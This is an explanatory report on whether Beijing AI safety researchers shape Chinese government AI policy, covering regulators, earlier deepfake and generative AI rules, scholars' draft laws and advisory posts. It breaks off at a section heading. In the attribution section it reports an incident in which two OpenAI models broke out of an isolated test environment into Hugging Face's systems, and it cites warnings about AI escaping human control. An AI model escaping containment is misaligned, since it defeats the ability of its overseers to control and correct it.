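# Whether Beijing AI Safety Researchers Shape Chinese Government AI Policy

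## The researchers, the policymakers and three answers to the question

Since about 2020, a small group of scientists and policy scholars in Beijing has publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. People might use AI to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by making weapons. Or they might lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, which specialists call loss of control. Nearly all of them work in or near institutions supported by the Chinese state, which is pushing hard to catch up with the United States in AI.

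Observers disagree about what the researchers' warnings achieve. Some think the researchers shape the policy of the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. Others think they mainly represent China to foreigners, or that officials let them speak and then carry on as before. The disagreement now has some practical importance because, after a summit in May 2026, the United States and China said they would open a government dialogue on AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan tried to work out whom the Americans should meet. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, repeatedly found that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold no real power in the Chinese system, while those who hold power often have little experience of dealing with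 outsiders or little wish to.

### The researchers

Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the group. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, before returning to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Graduates of his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, have founded leading AI start-ups. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint warnings. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024 he told the audience, "We have suddenly found a way to create a new species". He said this species would be far more powerful than humans and would certainly eliminate them if they did nothing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech at length. The speech leaves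 open whether the destruction would come from the machines themselves or from malicious people using them.

Zeng Yi came to the subject through brain-inspired AI and ethics. He was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for years, and by July 2026 he held a chair at Renmin University of China. He heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, also directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is a term from American AI laboratories for keeping systems smarter than people in line with human aims. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed, because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He argued that nobody can build an AI that is mathematically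 certain to be safe, so nobody should let AI make decisions for them. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported his remarks in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

Four months later he sounded much more accommodating. He said that safety and development do not have to be traded against each other, as 邢 (2026) reported in *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* for the state-run site Guangming Online. He also said that research had shown developers could make a model highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems, and that government could help by warning companies of hazards as a public service. The two statements are consistent, since a model can become much safer without becoming perfectly safe, but a ministry would find the later one far easier to act on.

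Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2023 he and Yao wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, warning that unchecked progress could end in human extinction. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

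Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now runs a centre for international security at Tsinghua. She is as concerned about rivalry between states as about AI itself. In a newspaper article of February 2025, she asked the great powers to leave room for cooperation on catastrophic risk. She also disagreed with Bengio, who has warned against releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find faults. Many of the world's leading developers of open models are Chinese, so her view of safety on this point matches her country's commercial interest.

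The rest of the group come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research laboratory founded in 2018. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015, at that time mostly with hope. According to Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he later helped write one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do anything a human mind can. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has since said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman and a former software executive, has signed joint statements with Western scientists.

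These researchers want quite different things from government, from Huang's call for faster work on defences to Zeng's opposition to letting AI decide anything for people. They are also not the only people in China working on AI safety. Logogram notes that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, and credits the Shanghai AI Laboratory, under Zhou Bowen, with much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

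### Who makes AI policy

The power to issue rules belongs to a layered set of Party and government bodies, not to any of the researchers. Sheehan has mapped these bodies but warns that parts of the map are informed speculation.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | The Party's top leaders; they give political direction and approval |
| State Council | The cabinet; it issues the major development plans, such as those of 2017 and 2025 |
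| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The main regulator; it leads on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content |
| National Development and Reform Commission | The economic planning commission; it coordinates AI policy across ministries and runs the 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | It co-signs the CAC's rules, and its institutes do much of the testing and standards work |
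| Ministry of Science and Technology | It led on early plans and ethical norms, and since 2023 has served as the office of a Party commission on science |
| TC260 | The national cybersecurity standards committee; under the CAC's guidance it writes technical standards that companies use to comply |

Almost all regulations come from the ministries, the planning commission and the CAC. The bodies above them set direction and give consent but seldom work on the details. Formal rank is also a poor guide to influence. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so its concerns can reach Xi through few intermediaries. The planning commission took on its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared and China's leaders saw how far behind they were, but Beijing never announced the arrangement and outsiders do not know how well it works. Agencies often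 act jointly. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry together issued opinions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities…* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in this system and finds a similar one in Washington. The institutions that know how to test advanced models lack the authority to act on the results, while the agencies with authority lack the specialists. No Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. The gap could give outside experts an opening to supply the missing knowledge, but it could equally leave them advising offices that cannot use it. The foreign ministry, for example, relies heavily on outside experts,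 including Xue's institute, where Fu is honorary dean, but it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the CAC or the planning commission.

A similar problem is that Xue's committee wrote its ethical norms for the science ministry, which has had a smaller part in domestic regulation since its reorganisation in 2023. Even so, Chinese officials listen to professors more than this might suggest. Sheehan (2024) pointed out in an earlier article, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them as policy develops, whereas Chinese business leaders are less willing and less able than American ones to shape public debate.

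### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it harder to identify the researchers' ideas in official documents. For years senior leaders have repeated a phrase that can be translated as "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable".

An engineer at BAAI could read that sentence as an instruction to build systems that do not cause accidents and that people can always switch off, while a national security official could read it as an instruction to keep the technology in Chinese hands, out of reach of foreign suppliers and hackers. The word "controllable" fits both readings because it does not specify who is to control what. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders had meant something close to national security and sovereign control.

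*Anquan* can also mean content security, the work of keeping what AI systems produce within the Party's political and information rules. For regulators, this meaning long came first. When the CAC began to regulate algorithms and deepfakes, it required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. These were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and material that infringed citizens' economic or social rights, not to test for dangerous capabilities, as the English phrase "safety evaluation" might suggest. A count of how often *anquan* appears in Chinese AI policy therefore shows almost nothing about concern with catastrophic risk. The word's meaning depends on whether the drafters also mention, for example, weapons, human control or "harmful information".

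The ambiguity may still help the researchers. A sentence is easier to get approved if several agencies can each interpret it in their own way, and a scientist worried about loss of control can work under a heading that a censor has already accepted.

### Three readings

On the influence reading, the researchers change what the party-state says or does about AI. Singer and colleagues called several of them "policy entrepreneurs", people who push an idea for years and look for the moment when officials have a use for it. They wrote that the group adapted ideas from foreign summits and scientific meetings to Chinese priorities. They thought it possible that this had begun to affect the leadership's thinking, but also wrote that the group held a "minority position" in a policy world still focused mainly on development.

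On the signalling reading, the researchers' main role is to represent China to foreign audiences. Chinese officials have a motive for wanting this, because they worry that other countries will write the international rules on AI without them. The usual example is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that several of the researchers launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Logogram reports that most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, many of them from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and that nobody had promoted them in English. This is evidence against a cruder version of the reading, in which the warnings are merely a performance for foreigners. It does not rule out a milder version, in which the scientists are sincere but owe their official backing to their usefulness abroad.

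The niche reading holds that the party-state lets the researchers speak but gives them little attention when it makes policy. The way Chinese officials seem to view AI supports this reading. They largely regard it as powerful but governable, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Officials who believe that ordinary regulation can manage AI can acknowledge warnings of extinction and let them be published without acting on them.

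Each reading leads one to expect different things.

| Where to look | If the influence reading is right | If the signalling reading is right | If the niche reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language rules | Duties on companies that deal with loss of control or weapons | General phrases at home, fuller ones in texts for foreigners | Rules on content, fraud and data, with catastrophic risk missing or optional |
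| Bodies that meet foreigners | They also do work in Chinese for ministries and companies | They publish in English only and have no domestic powers | They exist, but senior officials seldom use them |
| Budgets and staff | Money to test models inside China | Money for summits and dialogues | Very little; funds go to computing and adoption |
| A clash between safety and growth | Officials sometimes delay or restrict a model | Officials make a statement abroad and leave companies alone | Growth wins and the warnings continue |

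Some of these observations separate the readings better than others. Weak domestic rules would be expected under both the signalling and the niche readings, so telling those two apart requires looking at how much the state uses the researchers abroad. An English-only website counts against the influence reading but does not rule it out, since an organisation may begin with diplomacy and take on other work later. Singer and colleagues thought the experts might make a similar shift, using their international standing to gain influence at home. Different readings may also fit different people, since a former diplomat who writes for foreign readers may not be doing the same job as a computer scientist who lectures in Chinese.

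### Five levels of influence

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word, influence, for several things. It helps to separate five levels.

The weakest level of influence is access. A researcher sits on a committee, briefs an official or speaks at a state-run conference, and has the chance to persuade someone. The next level is vocabulary. Officials begin to use the researcher's terms, such as "loss of control", in speeches and documents, which takes very little effort. The agenda is harder to influence because that takes up officials' time. An agency treats the problem as its own, assigns people to it and commissions plans or standards that might otherwise never have existed.

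The fourth level is written rules, where a regulation or mandatory standard requires developers to do something about catastrophic risk. Soft law, meaning official principles and frameworks that carry no legal penalty, does not reach this level, although its wording may later appear in a binding text. The strongest level is enforcement, where officials check whether companies comply, and those that do not must change, delay or withdraw a model.

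Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. China's leaders could regularly speak of human extinction without any company having to run a test. The sequence can also skip a step, since a technical committee may put a requirement into a standard long before any leader mentions the subject. All three readings are compatible with the researchers having access, and two people who disagree about whether the researchers "have influence" may be thinking of different levels, one of vocabulary and the other of enforcement. The influence reading holds in a strong sense only if the researchers have affected at least the agenda, and preferably the rules.

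### The attribution problem

Even if an official text contains a warning much like Zeng's or Yao's, the similarity does not show that either researcher influenced it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Zeng had spoken in Beijing about extinction only four months earlier, so the two warnings may appear connected.

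Several other influences are just as plausible. Researchers at the American company Anthropic had recently warned that AI could escape control and even wipe out humanity, and The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, noted in September that their warnings had attracted attention in China. In July, OpenAI had admitted that two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) was among the Chinese news reports that took up AI safety again because of the incident. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since Xi met President Trump three days after the article appeared and the two discussed AI. And the Party puts so much weight on control that it could see the danger of an uncontrollable technology without a professor's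 advice.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 policy has swung between control and growth depending on the state of the economy and how China's leaders rate their own technology against that of other countries. If so, renewed confidence in Chinese models could lead to a turn towards safety, and the researchers would appear to have persuaded the government even though the change resulted from economic conditions.

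The influence of foreign debate is especially hard to separate from that of the Beijing researchers, because they helped create that debate. Yao and Xue co-wrote the 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio, so an official who took a phrase from it would have borrowed from both Tsinghua and abroad.

Government policy can also shape what researchers say. Chinese scholars who want to keep their standing generally avoid contradicting the Party's line, and some repeat messages that officials have asked them to promote. Logogram suggests that scholars have the most freedom on questions the leadership has not yet settled. A warning from 2021, before there was much of a line to follow, is therefore better evidence of what its author believed than the same warning in 2026. But showing that anyone in government acted on it would take something closer to a paper trail, such as an unusual phrase that passes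 from a scholar's proposal into a draft, or an official who names the person who wrote the clause.

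## How outside experts have shaped earlier AI rules

China's first binding AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. The officials who wrote them were concerned with online content, not human extinction, but the rules are still a useful test of whether outside experts shape policy, because researchers have traced some clauses to the outsiders who first proposed them.

### The policy funnel

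*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the fullest account of the process. Sheehan broke the finished regulations down into terms and requirements and looked for where each had first appeared. From this he built a four-layer model he calls the "policy funnel".

The first layer is real-world events and conditions. A new technology or a scandal gives officials a problem, and the state of the economy limits what they are willing to do about it.

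Xi Jinping's views and Party ideology then guide officials in deciding what counts as a problem. Xi can dictate policy when he takes a close interest, as he did with the COVID lockdowns, but Sheehan found no sign that he had done so with AI rules. State media had not described him as directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising quality of his known interventions. When Xi said in 2018 that AI must be *anquan*, reliable, and controllable, he set a goal and left others to work out the details.

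Sheehan calls the third layer the "world of ideas", where academics, think-tank researchers, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. Few will go against the Party's ideology, but Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open, perhaps because the questions were new and technical and ministries did not yet have entrenched interests to defend. He singled out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua. He also named the scholars Zhang Linghan, who teaches at a law university, Sun Ping, who studies delivery workers, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Xue is the only one of the Beijing safety researchers on that list.

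The last layer is the bureaucracy, which turns proposals into rules. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the CAC has few specialists in AI technology or AI law, so it may consult more than a hundred outsiders on a single regulation. Most only comment, but some draft parts of the text. One CAC bureau leads the drafting and sends its version to the other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public. After another round among the ministries, the CAC issues the final text, often co-signed by other agencies. The choice of experts depends partly on which bureau leads, because its head may already have a network of legal or technical advisers.

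Ideas pass through these layers in no fixed order and can go back and forth between them for years, as they did with deepfakes.

### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user called Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip spread immediately, and within two days he took it down and apologised. By April a subcommittee of the legislature had proposed changing the civil code to ban using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

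The CAC wanted something more thorough, so early in 2019 it asked an industry alliance, which CAICT in effect runs, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Shi Lin, a CAICT director, headed it. The members held workshops with academics and the big internet companies. In January 2020 they began asking companies for examples of software that could make or detect deepfakes. The work let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules before it had to write detailed ones.

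In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people began to worry about their privacy. In November, the CAC issued rules requiring labels on fabricated audio and video. Sheehan thinks it wrote them in a hurry, since their scope and labelling requirement were vague.

The top leadership became involved later, in December 2020, when the Party's Central Committee published a long list of legal work for the next five years that included deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Sheehan credits their inclusion to the CAC, which had spent three years establishing itself as the natural regulator of both.

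By then Tencent had changed the language of the debate. The company, which owns the messaging app WeChat as well as film and games businesses, stood to gain from AI-generated media. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Chinese state media had never used that term before. The CAC's draft regulation, published in January 2022, used "deep synthesis" in its title and never mentioned "deepfake". The final version followed in November, co-signed by the industry and public security ministries.

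The regulation may have been broader than Tencent wanted. To show how useful the technology could be, the company's researchers had included AI-written text and image enhancement under the new name, and the regulation covered those too. Although the term is unusual and the date of its first use is known, Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy debates.

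Sheehan had better evidence of outside influence on a clause in the regulation on recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into food-delivery workers, whose apps set delivery times so short that the workers ran red lights to meet them. The reporting drew on years of research by Sun Ping and other labour scholars, and it caused a public outcry. The CAC's draft of August 2021 included a clause requiring companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The clause had little to do with the CAC's usual concerns, and advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the public reaction were the reason for it. The state was less receptive to the workers themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

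The origin of the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must file information about their algorithms, is less clear. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, called for one in 2016 after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The CAC could have taken the idea from Liu, from New York, or from China's long practice of requiring registration in other areas.

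### How the generative AI rules became looser

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The final measures, dated 10 July, were much less burdensome for companies. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
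|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Companies must keep it from recurring within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties in the measures themselves | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service, with no fines |
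| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Research and in-house use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |

A few changes made the final rules stricter than the draft. Inspectors could now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, not just descriptions of them.

Sun and Zeng thought several revisions reflected comments from legal experts and industry. They named Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies, along with research institutes attached to bodies such as the industry ministry. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports that Chinese AI experts objected particularly to the clause on training data. No company could guarantee that the billions of pieces of text that go into a large model are true. MERICS counts the measures among the most heavily amended in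 the CAC's history.

The experts had a good argument, but officials also had their own reasons to concede. American export controls had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, and the economy was in a slump. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, stressed these pressures. As she wrote in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the state also invests in AI companies, supplies their data and buys their products, so it has little desire for strict regulation.

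Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, pointed out that the final text came out a day after Premier Li Qiang encouraged the big technology companies. But according to Sun and Zeng, the CAC had approved the final version internally on 23 May, about seven weeks earlier. Li's encouragement can therefore hardly have caused the changes, although the same worry about growth may have motivated both.

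The experts' objections probably explain the new wording on training data, which addresses their complaint almost exactly. The economy better explains the general leniency, including the removal of fines. In both cases the experts asked for something that companies wanted and that suited the leadership's economic aims, whereas a scientist who asks the government to hold back a powerful model has neither advantage.

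### The scholars' draft laws

In mid-2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a national AI law, and two groups of academics published full drafts of their own.

The first came out in August 2023 from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led by Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet and information law. DigiChina published an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The team proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of sensitive kinds of AI. A company would need a permit before developing anything on the list, and would have to ensure that people could intervene or take over at any time while the system was running. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, would have to set up an independent body, mainly of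 outsiders, to supervise their work.

These powers are substantial, and a government worried about loss of control could use them. But the drafters did not say what would go on the list, so a permit system could cover the most capable models or leave them out.

Readers disagreed about what had motivated the draft. Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum that Graham Webster introduced, contains several responses. Jason Zhou, who works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and arranged the translation, saw the sections on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging in their concerns about advanced AI. Johanna Costigan, a writer, praised the draft for keeping to practical regulation instead of predictions of doom. The text supports either reading, since a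 lawyer may want a person to be able to take over a machine for ordinary reasons, such as preventing accidents.

A second group published its draft in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven authors: Zhang Linghan, five other academics (nearly all at universities specialising in law) and an engineer from CAICT. None of the Beijing safety researchers is among them.

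Their draft nevertheless came closer to the safety researchers' concerns. It created a category of "critical AI", which included foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its risks at least once a year, report to the authorities and prepare for emergencies, and officials would carry out random inspections. A separate article required developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment", which means training a system to act in line with human values, and to report the results of regular safety assessments to the government.

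The text had large gaps, however. It left the thresholds for critical AI to be settled later, and defined general-purpose AI so broadly that the term could cover an ordinary chatbot. It also exempted scientific research and free, open-source AI from the whole law. Depending on how officials read those exemptions, a company might escape all these duties by making its model free and open-source, or avoid them during the research stage, when a dangerous ability might first appear.

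Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described the Academy's draft as centralised and precautionary and Zhang Linghan's as more flexible. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the Academy's second version, published in April 2024, had more detail on open-source AI and intellectual property. A third version kept the negative list.

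Neither draft has become law. The State Council had planned to send its own bill to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). In March 2026, the legislature's chairman promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). That November, the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on corruption, Antarctica and water, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists none on AI.

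The drafts could still be useful to whoever writes the official bill, but an earlier case gives reason for caution. Webster recalls in the forum's introduction that a government office asked scholars at the Academy of Social Sciences to work on a privacy law. They produced a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. By the time China passed a privacy law in 2021, technology had changed and little of the scholars' text survived.

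### Whether the safety researchers use the same route

These cases show that people outside the government can get a word, a worker's right or perhaps a whole registry into Chinese regulation, but not how often this happens. Sheehan worked backwards from existing rules, so he was bound to find proposals that had succeeded. His method can't be used to count the clauses that professors suggested but regulators never adopted.

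Most of the successful outsiders were lawyers, labour scholars, journalists, company researchers or engineers at a ministry's think tank. They worked on harms that had already happened, such as faked videos and injured delivery riders, and the public was often angry about them. The CAC, which monitors and censors online discussion, responds especially quickly to such anger. Catastrophic harms from AI, by contrast, are mostly predictions. The best-known Chinese experts who warn about them are computer scientists, while the CAC bureau that appears to have drafted the first two regulations specialises in law.

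Xue Lan has come closest to following the usual route. His institute has studied how other countries regulate algorithms and made recommendations for China. His committee's 2021 ethical norms state that humans should keep control of AI. But the science ministry, which received those norms, did not co-sign the regulations on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis.

Warnings about advanced AI circulate in the Chinese "world of ideas", though much of the material is foreign. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) found 61 mainland sources discussing four Western essays on the subject, most of them neutral in tone. It suggests that such ideas could reach regulators in the way Sheehan described, but does not trace any of them into a rule. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng Yi appeared on a panel about existential risk held by the American senator Bernie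 Sanders. A widely republished Chinese commentary on the event focused on Sanders's worries and his proposal for a treaty.

Safety ideas may get further when people other than safety researchers propose them. The article on value alignment came from a group made up mostly of legal scholars. Regulators could also act without a new law. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng suggested that the CAC could do this through the algorithm registry. Companies already have to assess their own systems when they register, and the CAC could tell them to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

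In September 2023, the industry alliance that had done the groundwork for the CAC's deepfake rules set up a similar group to support policy on AI safety and security (*anquan*). Shi Lin of CAICT, who led the earlier deepfake committee, heads the new group. If the government decides to write rules on loss of control, it is at least as likely to ask Shi's engineers for the technical details as it is to ask Zeng or Yao.

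## Advisory posts and access to leaders

Any influence Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have on Chinese policy probably comes partly through their advisory posts. Universities and research institutes publish lists of such posts, but the advice given is mostly private. The table below draws mainly on Tsinghua University's profile of Xue and the *Advisory and Working Groups* page on the website of BrainCog, Zeng's brain-inspired AI project.

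| Person | Post | Since | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Member, strategic advisory committee for the national AI plan | 2017 | Give officials strategic advice, especially on industry |
| Xue Lan | Chair, national expert committee on AI governance (science ministry) | 2021 or earlier | Draft principles and norms that carry no penalty |
| Xue Lan | Counsellor of the State Council | Unclear | Advise the cabinet |
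| Zeng Yi | Member, national expert committee on AI governance | 2019 | Help draft the same principles and norms |
| Zeng Yi | Member, AI committee of the national science and technology ethics committee | 2020 | Advise on research ethics |
| Zeng Yi | Chair, AI ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2021 | Advise one research institution |
| Zeng Yi | Deputy chair, governance committee of the AI Industry Alliance | 2021 | Work with companies on voluntary rules |

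None of these posts carries regulatory power, and some may have lapsed. Zeng's list is undated, and he may no longer lead the academy's committee now that he holds a chair at Renmin University.

Nearly half the entries on Zeng's full list are posts with UN agencies or foreign institutions. This fits the signalling interpretation, though prominent ethicists in other countries also hold such posts. His seat at the industry alliance sounds less prestigious but may be more useful in China. The alliance did the groundwork for the CAC's deepfake rules, so Zeng, who sits on a different committee there, has a connection to the engineers whom regulators consult.

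Singer and colleagues profile Andrew Yao and Fu Ying but mention no comparable government committee seat for either. Yao's authority comes from his scientific work and Fu's from her diplomatic career.

An advisory post may involve very little work. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the committee Xue joined in 2017. Its members included five industry representatives, one of whom told a newspaper that their job was to guide the government on AI, particularly on developing the industry. After the opening meeting, the only full-committee event that CSET found in Chinese press reports was in February 2019. Members may also have advised officials individually.

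### Whether the governance committee is still active

Xue's governance committee, which sits under the science ministry, is best known for its 2021 Ethical Norms. In March 2023, a reorganisation of Party and government bodies moved the ministry's planning of high-tech development to the industry ministry, according to the People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). The science ministry also became the office of the Party's new science commission.

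Analysts disagree about whether the reform weakened the ministry. The introduction to CSET's translation of the official *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) describes the ministry as weakened, but Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* argues that hosting the commission's office helps raise the ministry's power and influence. The plan closed several leading groups on science, but its passage on science bodies does not mention Xue's committee.

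The committee still formally existed two years later. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, listed Zeng as a board member in April 2025, and in June Singer and colleagues wrote that he "sits on" the committee. They described Xue's chairmanship in the past tense, although his undated Tsinghua profile still lists the title.

In 2026, several Chinese outlets introduced Xue without mentioning the committee. In April, the People's Daily's *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026) identified him as head of his Tsinghua institute. In July, *世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？* (2026), from the Shanghai news service Knews, called him a core designer of China's AI ethics norms, governance principles and development strategy, but gave only his Tsinghua posts. These omissions are weak evidence that the committee has closed, because the People's Daily also gave only one university title to each of the other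 two scholars it interviewed.

More tellingly, neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues credit the committee with anything later than the 2021 norms. Trivium China's *MoST just got more opaque* (2025) reports that the ministry has become increasingly secretive since 2023, so the committee could be writing internal papers. Most likely, though, it still exists but does little. If so, Xue's and Zeng's seats are better evidence of how the ministry regarded them around 2020 than of any influence they have now.

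The ministry is still interested in their subject. Sheehan considers the ministry the best Chinese counterpart for talks on where AI research is heading and its long-term effects.

### Xue's advice to the State Council

Xue's advice to the State Council as a counsellor is not public, but his published articles give some idea of what he wants. In *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (October 2026), he complained that countries had no way to recognise one another's safety tests. He called this a matter of survival, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale.

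He proposed that the first working groups of the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, deal with AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He also expected China and the United States to start their dialogue with a system for notifying each other of risks from the most advanced models.

Xue's proposals all concern diplomacy or international cooperation, and none would place new duties on Chinese developers. He presented China's approach as a response to the world's concerns that Xi Jinping had set out in a speech that July. He may well be more demanding in private, but the article fits the signalling reading better than the influence reading.

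### The ethics bodies

Zeng's other national post is with the science and technology ethics committee. Party leaders approved the plan for the committee in July 2019, aiming to make oversight of scientific ethics more complete and better coordinated, according to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee*.

The committee was at first a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council. When four agencies issued ethics rules for medical research in February 2023, they stated in their notice that the committee had deliberated on the rules and adopted them. A month later, the reorganisation made it an expert committee under the Party's new science commission. Ten bodies issued general measures on ethics reviews of research that September, and their notice recorded the commission's consent but no approval by the committee, whose experts may still have worked on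 the text.

In another respect, the change may have brought them closer to power. Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, heads the science commission. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in January 2025 he warned an audience at Davos about the risks of unchecked international competition in AI. But outsiders do not know whether any of Zeng's advice reaches Ding. Asia Society calls the ethics committee "enigmatic" and a separate group of scientists who advise the leadership "secretive".

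### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

In 2024 Xi sent Yao a public letter in reply to one from Yao. Singer and colleagues describe it as praise for his scientific work and mention nothing in it about the dangers of AI. Yao's career was reason enough for such a letter, even if he had never discussed extinction. He is a Turing Award winner who returned from the United States to teach, and China's leadership wants scientific self-reliance.

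The letter suggests that Yao's warnings had not damaged his standing. He had mentioned AI safety in public talks since about 2020, and Sheehan found that he spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. Xi's staff almost certainly knew this, and they could have praised another scientist if they had found it embarrassing.

Zeng's career supports the same conclusion. He joined the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2018, a year before he joined the science ministry's committee. In 2023 he signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he was still listed as a committee member in 2025. The party-state evidently does not treat such warnings as disloyal, which one would expect under both the influence reading and the niche reading.

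### Two lectures to the Politburo

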